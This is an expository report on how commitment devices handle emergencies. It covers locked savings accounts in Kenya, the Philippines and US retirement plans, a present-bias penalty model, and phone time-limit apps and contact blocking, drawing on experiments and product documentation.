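Most people in the Kenyan experiment had few other sources of money in an emergency. Many of their savings groups made loans, but nearly all paid out the main pot in a fixed order, so a member whose child fell ill could not simply take her turn early. A lock is much less risky for a Money Lock customer in Singapore who has a credit card, because *L* is small for her.

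Evidence from richer savers is consistent with this. Karlan and Linden (2025), in *Loose knots*, cite two American studies in which stricter accounts did better. In one, restricting withdrawals raised balances more than a non-binding pledge did. In the other, the account with the harshest penalty for early withdrawal attracted more deposits. Both studies differ from the Kenyan one in many other ways, so access to cash and credit may not be the only reason the results differ.

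Karlan and Linden's own trial, in Ugandan primary schools, suggests that emergencies are only part of the explanation. Children at 39 schools got their savings back as cash after each term, and children at another 39 got vouchers for school supplies and services. They saved more when they expected cash, even though neither group could withdraw anything if somebody fell ill during the term. Some savers may dislike committing money to a single use even when they are not worried about an emergency.

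*Commitments to Save* (2021), the research network J-PAL's review of 12 trials, describes a bank in the Philippines that told customers they could not withdraw their money until they reached a chosen goal or date, although its policy was to grant every request for a hardship exception. A year later, customers offered the account had 82% more in the bank than a comparison group. According to Dupas and Robinson, the effect had faded to a statistically insignificant 33% after two and a half years. Only 28% of customers offered the account opened one, and half of those never made another deposit.

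The hardship policy could keep a customer who asked for help from being wrongly blocked. Neither the policy nor the Kenyan officers' inability to refuse could reassure people who stayed away because they believed the lock was absolute. J-PAL advises banks always to allow emergency withdrawals, partly so that more people will sign up, but the exception can attract only savers who know about it when they decide whether to use the lock.

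## Emergency withdrawals from locked savings in the United States

American savers who knew in advance that they could withdraw locked money in an emergency locked away less than savers who had no way to withdraw it early. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Self Control and Liquidity*, gave $100 each to 550 adults who regularly answer online surveys for RAND, a research organisation. Participants split the money between a "Freedom Account", which they could empty at any time, and a "Goal Account", which stayed locked until a date they chose. Both accounts paid 22% annual interest, a rate set above that of a typical credit card so that few people would gain by withdrawing money to pay off a card. The researchers paid out the remaining balances about six months later, on 1 September 2011.

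### An exit that took one typed sentence

The researchers randomly assigned each person access to one type of Goal Account. One type banned early withdrawals, and another allowed them with a 10% penalty. A third, which the researchers called a "safety valve", used self-certification. It asked savers to type "I attest that I have a financial emergency" before withdrawing early. The website displayed a message that the researchers were relying on savers to be honest, but nobody checked the claims, and the site accepted any text.

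| Goal Account on offer | People offered it | Share of money locked | People who locked any money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency exit by self-certification | 150 | 45% | 75% |
| 10% penalty | 100 | 46% | 83% |
| No early withdrawal | 150 | 54% | 91% |
| Choice of the last two | 150 | 50% | 81% |

People who could choose between the ban and the penalty put 34% of their money under the ban and 16% under the penalty. The ban's lead over the self-certified account is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain after adjusting for age, income and other traits.

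An earlier experiment with 495 people produced the same ranking. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put 39% of the money in the locked account if early withdrawals carried a 10% penalty, 45% if the penalty was 20%, and 56% if early withdrawals were banned.

These results do not support J-PAL's advice that banks should always allow emergency withdrawals, partly to attract savers. The American savers also behaved differently from the Kenyans who seemed reluctant to use a box they could not open for illness. But the Americans were dividing a gift of $100, and most of them presumably had other money for a crisis. The Kenyan Lockbox also limited what savers could buy. *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2019), the final version of the paper, suggests that this may put people off even if they value a limit on when they can spend.

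American studies of softer restrictions have produced conflicting results. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) report in *Self Control and Commitment* that, in a related experiment by Burke, Luoto and Perez-Arce, an account that relied on a psychological commitment attracted larger balances than one that banned early withdrawals. They suggest that savers offered the softer account may have saved more because the researchers encouraged them to think about their goals.

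### How many people used the exit

The final version gives only an upper limit on how many people used the emergency exit. Of the 85 people who received a self-certified account with the split they had asked for, 32 (37.6%) made some withdrawal before the last day. That count includes withdrawals after the goal date, when nobody needed to claim an emergency, and apparently withdrawals from the Freedom Account. In the group with the ban, which had no emergency exit, 38.3% made a withdrawal, so the exit may account for few of the 32.

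The experiment gives better evidence on whether the account restrained anyone. After participants had chosen a split, the researchers overruled about half of them at random and put their whole $100 in the Freedom Account. Sixty days later, people under the ban had kept about 15 percentage points more of their money than the overruled people in the same group (standard error 5). With the self-certified account, the difference was almost exactly zero (standard error 5). By day 180, the ban's advantage had shrunk to 11 points and could have been due to chance, but the self-certified account still showed no benefit.

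Beshears and colleagues suspect that the sentence was a weak barrier because lying about an emergency was too easy. In their 2011 version, they suggest another reason the account drew less money: people who do not expect a financial emergency may see little point in an account built around one. Both explanations could be true. The experiment was also a mild test, since people offered this account left an average of $55 of the $100 unlocked and could spend that first.

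None of this shows that self-certification fails when more is at stake. A saver who types a false sentence to get $45 of someone else's money may still hesitate to sign one for a pension fund.

### Whether savers regretted the lock

At the end of the year, the researchers in the earlier experiment asked participants whether they would divide the money differently with hindsight, and the answers give a rough measure of wrongful blocks. Among the 96 people under a ban who answered, 7 would have left more of it free and 11 would have locked up more. Among the 288 with a penalty account, 23 would have left more free and 50 locked up more.

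Regret at having locked away too much was no more common under a ban on early withdrawals (7%) than under a penalty (8%). This is reassuring about small sums, since the endowments were $50, $100 or $500, but about a fifth of participants did not answer. Losing access to $50 is also unlikely to prevent anyone from having an operation, so the potential harm from an account that size was mostly inconvenience.

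### How large a penalty separates temptation from need

Beshears and colleagues use a model to explain why people might prefer a strict account. In it, a saver deposits a dollar now and can spend it either soon or later. Each dollar she spends later, on whatever she is saving for, is worth 1 to her. If she leaves the money alone, it earns interest *r*, so she gets 1 + *r*.

The saver might spend the money early on a tempting purchase or an emergency, and she does not know today which will come up. A dollar spent on a tempting purchase is worth *b*, which is less than 1 + *r*, so from today's point of view the purchase is a waste. A dollar spent on an emergency is worth *g*, which is more than 1 + *r*.

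When the moment arrives, the saver is more impatient than she is now. She multiplies the value of any later benefit by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.7, a dollar of later benefit feels like 70 cents.

The account charges a penalty *p*, so that taking out $1 reduces her balance by $(1 + *p*). The withdrawal costs her (1 + *r*)(1 + *p*) of later spending, but to her impatient later self this feels like β(1 + *r*)(1 + *p*). She compares that figure with what the money would buy now. The penalty stops the tempting purchase if

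β(1 + *r*)(1 + *p*) > *b*,

and it still permits the emergency withdrawal if

β(1 + *r*)(1 + *p*) < *g*.

If β = 0.7, *r* = 0, *b* = 0.9 and *g* = 3, the first condition requires a penalty above 0.9/0.7 − 1, or about 29%, and the second requires one below 3/0.7 − 1, or about 329%. Any penalty in between deters withdrawals made out of temptation but still allows emergency ones, without anyone having to judge which is which, whereas a ban blocks both.

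The range depends heavily on how serious the emergency is. If *g* is only 1.1, as it might be for a car repair that could wait a few weeks, the upper limit falls to about 57%.

| Penalty | How a $1 withdrawal feels | Temptation (*b* = 0.9) | Mild emergency (*g* = 1.1) | Grave emergency (*g* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.70 | Withdraws | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| 10% | $0.77 | Withdraws | Withdraws | Withdraws |
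| 40% | $0.98 | Leaves it | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| 100% | $1.40 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Withdraws |
| Ban | No withdrawal possible | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A 10% penalty doesn't help this saver, because she would give in to the purchase anyway and pay the penalty on top. If she knows this about herself, she will avoid the 10% account and may choose the ban, as many participants did.

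The ban is better for her than no lock only if an emergency is unlikely enough. With *g* = 3, the ban is worth 1 to her and an unlocked dollar is worth 0.9(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, where *q* is the chance of an emergency, so the ban is better only if *q* is below about 1 in 21. For a Kenyan mother who expected her child to have malaria before the box opened, *q* would be far higher.

The typed sentence fits the same scheme. Because lying is unpleasant, self-certification works like a penalty that falls only on people without an emergency. In principle that is better than any fine. Beshears and colleagues note that the self-certified account and the 10% account would attract about the same amount of money if lying felt roughly as bad as losing 10%. A penalty of that size would be far too small for the saver in the example.

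Real savers seem to have found a 10% penalty more daunting than she does. In the earlier experiment, only 16 of the 363 people offered a penalty account ever paid a penalty. But many of the others had no reason to withdraw early, because they still had money in the Freedom Account.

### The emergency user still pays

When a locked savings account allows early withdrawals for a penalty, savers pay the penalty even in an emergency. At 40%, a saver who withdraws $1,000 for a hospital bill loses another $400, even though she didn't set the lock to prevent such withdrawals. She would probably have accepted this when she set the lock, because each dollar is worth $3 to her in the emergency and costs her $1.40.

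In the mild emergency, the same penalty makes her give up $1.40 of later spending for something worth $1.10. She accepts this only because her impatient later self values the $1.40 at 98 cents. By the standards she held when she set the lock, she would have done better to leave the money alone. No penalty can both stop the temptation and make the exit worth using in a mild emergency, because the first requires a penalty above 29% and the second requires one below 10%.

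The same reasoning narrows the useful range for a grave emergency to between 29% and 200%. Between 200% and 329%, the later self would still pay, but the earlier self would think the price too high.

For someone with little money, a withdrawal penalty can have the same effect as a ban. If a hospital requires a $1,000 deposit and she has exactly $1,000 in the account, a 40% penalty leaves her with at most $714, and the hospital will turn her away. A saver with $5,000 locked can pay both the deposit and the penalty. The model leaves out this difference because it treats every dollar spent in an emergency as equally useful, even when a partial payment is useless.

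As with the other locks, the cost falls mostly on people without credit or spare cash.

### Leaving some money free

The saver in that model puts her whole dollar in one account and faces only two kinds of need. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) covers a more general problem, in which the saver can choose almost any restriction on her later self. She knows that she will be impatient, but she does not yet know how badly she will need money, and she will not be able to prove her need to anyone when the time comes.

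Beshears and colleagues describe a minimum-savings rule as the best choice. Under this rule, a saver keeps part of her money completely free and locks the rest, with no early withdrawal at any price. Someone with $10,000 might leave $3,000 free and lock $7,000. A Singaporean who uses Money Lock for part of her savings does much the same thing.

If her roof then needs a $2,500 repair, she can pay for it from her unlocked savings. If she needs $5,000 for an operation, she is $2,000 short and can't withdraw the rest. This wrongful block is a known drawback of the rule. Letting her withdraw locked money for a penalty would help in that case, but she would later also use the option for lesser needs, and every penalty is money lost. Under the theorem's assumptions, she does better to choose carefully how much to leave unlocked than to allow early withdrawals with a penalty.

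Beshears and colleagues extended the result to savers who cannot get a perfect lock, for example because the law caps penalties. Such a saver should still use two accounts, one free and one with the highest penalty available. They also showed that a saver who can choose among a free account, a penalty account and a ban on early withdrawals will never strictly prefer the penalty account to the ban. Participants' choices roughly matched this. Of the 150 people offered all three, 37 used the ban but not the penalty account, and only 8 did the reverse. Another 76 used both, and most of these set different dates for the two accounts. On average, they chose shorter commitments for the penalty account than for the ban.

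The theorem depends on how needs are distributed, and its conditions may fail for the emergencies that matter most. It requires the possible needs to form a continuous range. Beshears and colleagues checked 18 distributions from two statistics textbooks and found that 14 always satisfy their conditions. One of the exceptions is the Pareto distribution, which can make extreme values fairly common.

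A family may well face ordinary bills and temptations in most months and something far worse once in a decade. The example with *b* = 0.9 and *g* = 3 follows this pattern, with nothing in between. In that case, a 40% penalty works better than the ban because it permits the emergency withdrawal while still deterring all others. Unlocked savings can cover small and medium emergencies, but a household would have to leave most of its savings unlocked to be ready for the worst one.

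The theorem also assumes that nobody can verify a need. An enforcer who can check whether an emergency is real has options that the saver in the theorem lacks.

### Failures that are not emergencies

A penalty works only if it is large enough, and savers who choose their own may set it too low. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas, and a marketer then helped each of them make a savings plan for a large expense such as school fees or house repairs. The bank offered a random half of them an account that committed them to deposit a fixed amount every week or fortnight. Savers chose their own penalty for falling behind, and the bank would give the money to charity.

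About 27% of those offered the account took it. Of these, 55% defaulted and paid the penalty they had chosen, which was between 150 and 300 pesos, or about a day's wage.

Emergencies probably caused only a minority of the defaults. More than half of the people who defaulted did so right after opening the account, and most customers either made no deposit after the opening balance or completed the whole plan. If emergencies had been the main cause, defaults would have been spread over the life of the plans, which typically lasted 137 days. If emergencies happened at a constant rate and caused 55% to default by the end, only about one in seven defaults would come in the first two weeks.

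John thinks many customers chose penalties that were too small because they underestimated their own impatience. Suppose that the saver in the earlier example has a true β of 0.7 but believes it is 0.85. She calculates that a 6% penalty will stop her from making the tempting purchase and picks 10% to be safe, but she needs 29%. She makes the purchase, pays the penalty and ends up worse off than if she had never locked the money.

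Two other findings fit this explanation. Among equally impatient people, those who seemed more aware of their impatience were less likely to open the account. The more aware people who opened one chose higher penalties and defaulted less. John considers other causes, including shocks that hit many families at once, over-optimism about income and conflict within households. Some of the defaults may have followed a real crisis. A customer who had just lost her income would have owed the same penalty, a day's wage, as one who no longer wanted to save.

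Despite the defaults, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more in the bank by their goal dates than a comparison group, even after penalties. A second account, which only restricted withdrawals, raised savings by 148 pesos. Some customers with this second account had locked their money until they reached a target amount, and 79% of all its customers never made another deposit. Anyone who had set a target amount and stopped depositing had money locked with no release date, until the bank's fees for inactive accounts used it up.

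Inertia probably explains the contrast with the American experiment. The American participants received their money at the start and could keep it locked by doing nothing, whereas John's savers broke their commitments if they failed to act every week or two.

If most people who fall short have no emergency, wanting to get out of a commitment is weak evidence of an emergency. An enforcer that excused every failure would mostly excuse people who had changed their minds. But strict enforcement does not help a saver who set her penalty too low either, because she pays it and still does not save.

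### The rules for retirement accounts

The largest locked savings in the United States are for retirement, mostly in 401(k) plans, which employers run, or individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people open for themselves. Anyone who withdraws money before age 59½ normally owes a tax penalty of 10% of the withdrawal, on top of any income tax. Many 401(k) plans let workers borrow from their own accounts without a penalty. Beshears and colleagues cite a comparison of six developed countries in which American employer plans were unusually easy to draw on early.

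US law waives the penalty for a list of situations. The list for IRAs that Beshears and colleagues gave in 2019 included:

- permanent disability;
- medical costs above 7.5% of income;
- health insurance premiums during a long spell of unemployment;
- college costs;
- up to $10,000 towards a home, for people who had not owned one in the previous two years;
- certain natural disasters.

These are exemptions as this report uses the term, because lawmakers named them in advance. The list does not separate emergencies from other expenses. It includes college fees and a first home, which the stricter pension rules mentioned earlier exclude, but not repairs to a car that a worker needs to get to her job.

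The rules for withdrawing money are also separate from the rules for avoiding the penalty. An IRA owner can withdraw at any time if she accepts the tax. A worker with a 401(k) may first have to show her employer's plan that she qualifies for a hardship withdrawal, and she may owe the 10% penalty even if she does. For instance, a plan can release money to prevent an eviction, but that reason alone doesn't exempt her from the penalty.

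The first of these hurdles is now lower. Employers once had to verify that the worker was in hardship, but according to Beshears and colleagues, a 2017 IRS memo let them rely on workers to substantiate their own claims. A 2018 law ended the requirement to take out a loan first. It also ended a rule that barred workers from contributing for six months after a hardship withdrawal, which had kept them from rebuilding their savings during that time.

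Since 2024, the SECURE 2.0 Act has also allowed a penalty-free withdrawal of up to $1,000 a year for emergency personal or family expenses. Employers can decide whether their plans offer it. The worker certifies in writing that she has such an expense, and the plan administrator may accept this without further proof. This resembles the typed sentence of 2011, although people may find it harder to lie in a signed statement about their taxes than in a statement to researchers about a gift.

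The $1,000 cap limits both what someone can gain from a false claim and how much the waiver can help in a real emergency. The waiver can save a person at most $100 a year, which is 10% of $1,000. A worker who withdraws $3,000 to avoid eviction would owe a penalty of $200 instead of $300. For IRA owners, who could already withdraw their money, that $100 is the whole benefit. Access to $1,000 may matter much more to a worker who could not otherwise have withdrawn from their plan.

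A worker who has taken one of these withdrawals generally cannot take another from the same plan in the next three calendar years unless she has repaid the first or has since contributed at least as much. A worker who still contributes every month will soon meet this condition, but one who has had to stop, perhaps because of the same emergency, may not.

The number of these withdrawals doesn't show how many were for real emergencies, because nobody checks. Figures for all early withdrawals have the same weakness. Beshears and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2010, for every dollar that households under 55 put into retirement accounts, they took out 20 cents early with a penalty and another 21 cents without one. That was soon after a deep recession, when many families were in trouble. The withdrawals with a penalty include some for genuine emergencies and some for holidays.

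Plan managers call these withdrawals "leakage", and one remedy would be a higher penalty. Beshears and colleagues argue that the best penalty for a present-biased saver is roughly 1 − β. If β is 0.7, that is 30%, or three times the current rate. They also argue that a system for everyone should give more weight to the people with the worst self-control, since they have the most to lose. A higher penalty might not deter savers. When the locked account in the earlier experiment paid 23% interest and the free one 22%, people locked up about 60% of their money whether the account had a 10% penalty, a 20% penalty or a ban on withdrawals. Retirement accounts have a similar advantage because of their tax treatment.

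But those participants were deciding where to put a gift. A worker who has put most of her savings into a 401(k) for the tax advantage may have little saved elsewhere when she falls ill. If the penalty rose from 10% to 30%, she would pay three times as much for a withdrawal she would have wanted to allow, unless her illness fits one of the exemptions or $1,000 is enough.

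## Phone time limits that shut out maps, messages and work

In South Korea, *GoalKeeper* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2019) tested an Android app that locked people out of their phones once they reached a daily time limit they had set themselves. The experiment recorded some wrongful blocks in users' own words, whereas researchers in the savings studies mostly had to infer them from low balances or savers' later regrets.

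### Three ways to enforce a daily limit

The researchers recruited 44 students who thought they used their phones too much, and got usable records from 36. For the first week the app only measured normal use. In each of the next three weeks the students tried a different version of the app, in an order that varied from person to person. They set their limits on Monday, one for weekdays and one for the weekend, and could change them once during the week.

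The mildest version showed a warning when a student passed the limit and again after every 15 minutes of further use. The second locked the phone for one minute, allowed 15 minutes of use, then locked it for five minutes, and so on up to locks of an hour. The strictest locked it until midnight. Both kinds of lock left calls and contacts open for emergencies. The researchers had concluded that blocking everything else could not seriously affect anyone's daily activities.

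| | Warning | Short locks | Lock until midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in weekday use (minutes a day) | 32 | 50 | 74 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Students who changed their limit | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Students who liked this version best | 33% | 53% | 14% |

The drop in phone use under the warning could be due to chance, and 92% of the students pressed the button to carry on when the warning appeared. The midnight lock cut weekday use by about 42 minutes more than the warning did (95% confidence interval 9 to 74). At weekends the three versions did about equally well. The only clear difference in frustration scores was between the warning and the midnight lock.

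Few of the students with the most to gain from a strict lock preferred it. A questionnaire classed 24 of the 36 students as addicted to their phones. Of those 24, ten liked the warning best and only three chose the midnight lock.

### Locked out on the way home

One student used a navigation app to drive to an unfamiliar shopping centre, and the phone locked on the way back. Another was on a bus to a different city and had nearly reached the day's limit when a friend sent a map of where to meet. The phone locked before the student could look at it. A third had to write up an experiment while the data was on the locked phone.

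All three students would probably have wanted an exception, so these were wrongful blocks. The students described discomfort, anger and stress, but none reported serious harm, so these cases were not emergencies.

The limit applied to total minutes, whatever the student was doing, so following a map used it up as fast as watching videos. Suppose a student with a three-hour limit navigates for 100 minutes to reach a friend's house and spends 40 minutes there on messages. She will lose the map 40 minutes into the drive home without having wasted any time on her phone. On unusual days, people use up the limit faster and also need their phones more, so the lockout tends to come when it does the most harm.

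Students hardly minded being locked out of their phones at 11pm, but they were much more frustrated when the lock began before about 8 or 9pm. A lock that starts at 6pm and ends at midnight lasts six hours, whereas the short locks never lasted more than one. A student who preferred the short locks said they rarely caused worry about needing the phone in an emergency.

### Limits set "just in case"

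Half of the 36 students said the prospect of a lock was their main consideration when choosing limits. One added an hour for the midnight lock "just in case", and another set a tighter limit for the warning because exceeding it had no real consequences. Among these 18 students, limits were looser under the midnight lock than under the warning, but across all 36 the difference could be due to chance.

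Students also kept minutes in reserve. On weekdays, they finished an average of 50 minutes under their limit with the midnight lock and two minutes over it with the warning. One student tried to save 20 minutes for important calls and messages, although the lock would not have blocked calls.

Keeping minutes in reserve resembles what the Kenyan savers did when they seem to have put less in a box they could not open for illness, but it did less damage here. The savers could easily spend the money they kept out of the box on something else, whereas a phone user who keeps 20 minutes in reserve and never needs them has used the phone less, as intended. The midnight lock still produced the largest fall in weekday use.

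The students could override their time limit by changing it once a week. Most who did said they were away from their routine, for example on a business trip or visiting friends. One raised the limit before a bus journey to Seoul. But another added three hours after a lock interrupted a sports match, and a third did the same for an addictive game. The app accepted any reason and restricted only the number of changes, so a student who used the week's change for a match on Tuesday had none left for a trip on Thursday.

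### Why an exemption for calls was not enough

The exemption for calls covers the worst cases, because a user can still phone for an ambulance. It might also have helped the student on the bus, who could have called the friend for directions. But a silenced phone or a blocked number can stop a call from getting through, and many urgent needs no longer involve a call.

People use their phones to follow maps, arrange by message to collect a child, and move money through a banking app. Someone signing in to a hospital's website on a borrowed computer may need a code from her own phone. A phone lock can also delay access to locked savings. A Trust Bank customer starts the 12-hour wait for his savings by tapping a card against his phone, so if the phone is locked until midnight, the wait may not begin until then. These examples are hypothetical, but GoalKeeper would have blocked these ordinary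 uses of a phone.

A designer could exempt more apps. *LocknType* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019), another experiment with the same lead researcher, made people type a string of digits before opening certain apps. In a three-day pilot with ten people, most strongly suggested exempting messaging and email. They used both for work, and friends or colleagues sometimes expected a quick reply. The researchers exempted both in the main trial.

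The exemption gave people another way to keep using their phones. When participants in the main trial gave up on opening a restricted app, they switched to an unrestricted one in about half of cases, most often for messaging. Time in unrestricted apps rose by about 32%, and total phone time did not fall. Some of that time may have been well spent, since a few participants said the interruption reminded them to arrange a meeting.

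Even the exemption for calls created a loophole in GoalKeeper. Two participants found that the lock screen did not return after they made a phone call. They kept using their phones, and the researchers had to discard their data.

Exempting an app from a time limit exempts everything the app can do. A user can open a web browser to find the nearest pharmacy or to read gossip all evening, and if she sets her exemptions in advance, she has to allow both uses or neither.

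Exemptions sometimes fail. In *Application being blocked with time limit even though allowed*, an app developer reports complaints from parents who had limited all apps on a child's iPhone but exempted the developer's. After the iOS 26 update, the phone blocked it anyway. Apple released iOS 27 in September 2026, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Adds New Parental Controls* (2026). 9to5Mac (2026) reports that in this version, apps and contacts marked "Always Allowed" should stay available even when a parent pauses the phone. An adult who relies on an exemption for emergencies would be wise to test it before leaving home.

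### Ways out of current phone locks

Apple's built-in tool, Screen Time, is the easiest to override. According to Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad*, users can set a daily app limit that resets at midnight, or schedule a period of "Downtime" when only calls and chosen apps work. They can delete an app limit at any time. Calls to known emergency numbers always work.

A user can dismiss a limit by tapping "Ignore Limit" unless she has set a passcode. The option to fully block an app appears only after she sets one, according to iDownloadBlog's *Fix Screen Time App Limits not working at all in iOS 26*. During Downtime, entering the passcode opens an app for 15 minutes, an hour or the rest of the day. The passcode restrains her very little if she chose it herself. If she asks a friend to choose it, the friend enforces the limit and can ask why she needs the app.

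Brick is a small device that a user taps with her phone to block chosen apps, and taps again to unblock them. She can leave it at home and go out with the apps blocked. If she loses it or needs an app while she is away, she can use one of five emergency unlocks from the settings without giving a reason. When they run out, she can fill in a form or send an email, and the company restores them within two business days.

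The emergency exit from AppBlock's Strict Mode depends on which lock the user chose. According to AppBlock's *Emergency*, someone who set a timer or a fixed schedule can get out through the app. The first request is quick, but later ones require retyping a long text and waiting longer each time. Other locks require users to enter a PIN, plug in a charger, wait out a cooling-off period or get a trusted person's approval. If they can't, they have to ask the company's support staff for a one-time code. AppBlock's *Emergency unblock is not working* says staff try to reply within 24 hours.

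| Lock | Who can lift it in an emergency | How fast | What discourages habitual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen Time, no passcode | Anyone holding the phone | One tap | Almost nothing |
| Screen Time, friend's passcode | The friend | Once the user reaches the friend | Having to ask |
| Brick | A user with an emergency unlock left | At once; otherwise up to two business days | A supply of five |
| AppBlock, timer or schedule | Any user with an internet connection | Quickly at first; later perhaps ten minutes or more | Typing and longer waits |
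| AppBlock, other locks | A user who contacts support | Up to about 24 hours | Having to ask the company |

A driver who loses her map at 9pm on a Friday can get it back almost immediately if she uses Screen Time without a passcode. With Brick she needs a minute at the roadside, but if she has used all five unlocks, she may have to wait until Tuesday. If she locked AppBlock with a PIN and left the PIN at home, the emailed code may not arrive until Saturday evening, and she may be unable to read it if she has also blocked her email.

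### A fixed number of overrides

Brick doesn't require proof of an emergency for any of its five unlocks, so someone with a craving can use one as easily as someone with a real emergency. The possibility of needing an unlock later should discourage the person with a craving, but it is a weak deterrent when all five remain and becomes a strong one only when few are left.

Suppose a user has a one in ten chance each week of urgently needing a blocked app while she is away from her Brick, and she wants her remaining unlocks to last another ten weeks. If she still has all five and uses one on a craving, her chance of running short rises from almost zero to about 0.2%. If she has only one left and uses it, the chance rises from 26% to 65%. An impatient user may therefore waste the first four without much thought and have little protection when something serious happens.

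Brick's resets ease this problem but also weaken the limit. The company's instructions mention no maximum number of resets, so a user willing to fill in a form every few weeks can have as many unlocks as she likes. The two-day wait still keeps her from getting more immediately.

AppBlock's timer locks allow unlimited overrides, but each override takes more effort than the last, so users don't go suddenly from free exit to no exit. In both systems, though, earlier lapses make a later emergency harder to deal with. A user who has given in to temptation four times waits longer when her child is ill than a user with the same need who has never given in.

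A trial of television and tablet limits also used a fixed allowance. In *StandUPTV*, Keadle, Hasanaj and colleagues (2025) gave 110 adults a programme to halve their recreational screen time. Half of them had screens that locked once they used up the week's allowance. This group could delay a lock by 60 minutes once a week, for example to finish a show. Because the delay renews weekly, someone who uses it on a lapse has another the next week. But if unused delays do not carry over, people have little reason to save one near the end of the week.

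The trial cannot show whether that allowance helped, because every participant with the lock had it and the results do not include how often they used it. After 16 weeks, screen time had fallen by 103 minutes a day with the basic programme plus the lock and by 88 with the basic programme alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Keadle and colleagues also recorded two injuries, a severe concussion and one that the participant did not describe, and judged both unrelated to the programme.

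### Paying in time and effort

AppBlock's typing task works like the early-withdrawal penalty on a savings account, except that it takes the user's time instead of money. *LocknType* offers the best evidence on how people respond to such a delay. For two weeks, 40 people who wanted to use their phones less met one of three obstacles whenever they opened a restricted app. Pressing "OK" took about two seconds and put them off 13% of the time. Typing 10 digits took seven seconds and put them off 27% of the time, and typing 30 digits took 17 seconds and put them off 48% of the time.

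Some participants responded as a designer would hope. One needed the definition of a word to follow a lecture and typed every number the phone required. Another wanted to look up a celebrity's age while watching television, mistyped the digits and gave up.

But willingness to spend time is a poor measure of need. One participant said he typed the 30 digits because he had nothing but time. Another found it hard to read and type them while walking. Only 45% of attempts at the 30-digit task succeeded first time, and someone whose hands are shaking would presumably do worse. The task burdens someone in a hurry much more than someone who is bored. AppBlock's version can also fail altogether if the phone has no internet connection or the user cannot type one of the characters.

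A small obstacle seems better at stopping habitual checking than at reducing total use. Participants opened the restricted apps about half as often, but each visit lasted nearly twice as long, so the time they spent in those apps barely changed. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a later trial of an app called One Sec, in which a short pause with an option to turn back cut openings by 57% over six weeks among 280 people.

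### Restrictions that users can switch off

A restriction that a user can lift with a single tap will almost never block her wrongly, but it is less clear whether it still restrains her. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SwitchTube* with 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Each participant used three versions of a video app, one week per version.

The "Explore" version opened on a page of recommended videos, played the next video automatically and skewed search results towards viral clips. The "Focus" version opened on a search bar, hid recommendations by default and stopped after each video. The third version let people switch between them at any time, so they could look up how to fix a flat tyre without distraction and still browse on a free evening.

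| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Fit with personal goals (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Median minutes of use in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

The switchable version scored highest on all three ratings. It clearly beat Explore on each, but its lead over Focus could be due to chance except in satisfaction. People switched modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. They often searched in Focus mode and turned on recommendations only after watching what they came for. Lukoff and colleagues think the switch worked because people did not face temptation at the start, so they had less need to resist it.

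This is encouraging evidence about what people enjoy using, but weaker evidence about self-control. The switch is hardly a precommitment by Elster's definition, since it removes no options. Everyone tried it last, after two weeks with the app, so the lower viewing time may partly reflect fading interest. The recommendations were not personalised, which probably made them easier to resist than YouTube's own. The researchers did not measure time on YouTube itself, where these participants had been spending a median of 87 minutes a day on their phones.

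Other research on limits that users can ignore is mixed. Vu and Tagliabue (2025), in *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, asked some of their 17 participants to use Apple's app limits and Downtime for a week. They found no significant fall in screen time, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) cites a study by Hoong that found Apple's limits can reduce time in the apps they cover.

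The app Wellspent shows a full-screen reminder when someone reaches a limit she has set for a social media app. In a randomised trial, *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, people stopped using the social media app within a minute after about a third of these reminders. In the last week, when using Wellspent was voluntary, 78% kept it. A companion paper, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, found that participants spent less time on their most troublesome apps, but their scores for problematic social media use did not clearly improve.

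An easy exit also protects users from software faults. In February 2026, joshua_tree7 complained in *App Limit bug in ios 26* that charging their iPhone triggered limits on apps that had hardly been open that day. The owner could still ignore the limit or add time. If the limits had been impossible to override until midnight, the same fault could have blocked a map or banking app for hours.

Strict blocks can bring larger benefits to people who keep them, but many people do not keep them. Hersko's *Two-week smartphone internet block unlocks health benefits, study finds* describes a 2025 trial in which 467 people agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on other devices. Attention, mental health and well-being improved on average. But only 57% of participants installed the block and only a quarter kept it for the full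 two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Some may have removed it because they urgently needed a map or a message, and others because they missed the internet, but the completion rate alone doesn't show how many had each reason.

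## Blocked contacts and silenced calls that carry urgent news

If a woman has blocked her former partner's number and he texts that their child is in hospital, her phone shows her nothing, so she has no reason to ask for an exception. By contrast, a driver whose phone locks her out of its map knows at once what she has lost and can look for a way to get it back. The ways out of savings locks and app limits all depend on the person who set the restriction noticing that it is in the way. When a block stops a message, only the sender can notice, and the sender may be the person the recipient wanted to avoid.

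### What happens to a blocked call or text

An iPhone does not ring when a blocked number calls. The caller can leave a voicemail, but the owner gets no alert, according to Apple's *Block phone numbers, contacts and email addresses on your iPhone or iPad*. The magazine iPhone Life says the owner can find these voicemails by checking the bottom of the voicemail screen. Texts from the number never arrive, and the sender gets no notice of this.

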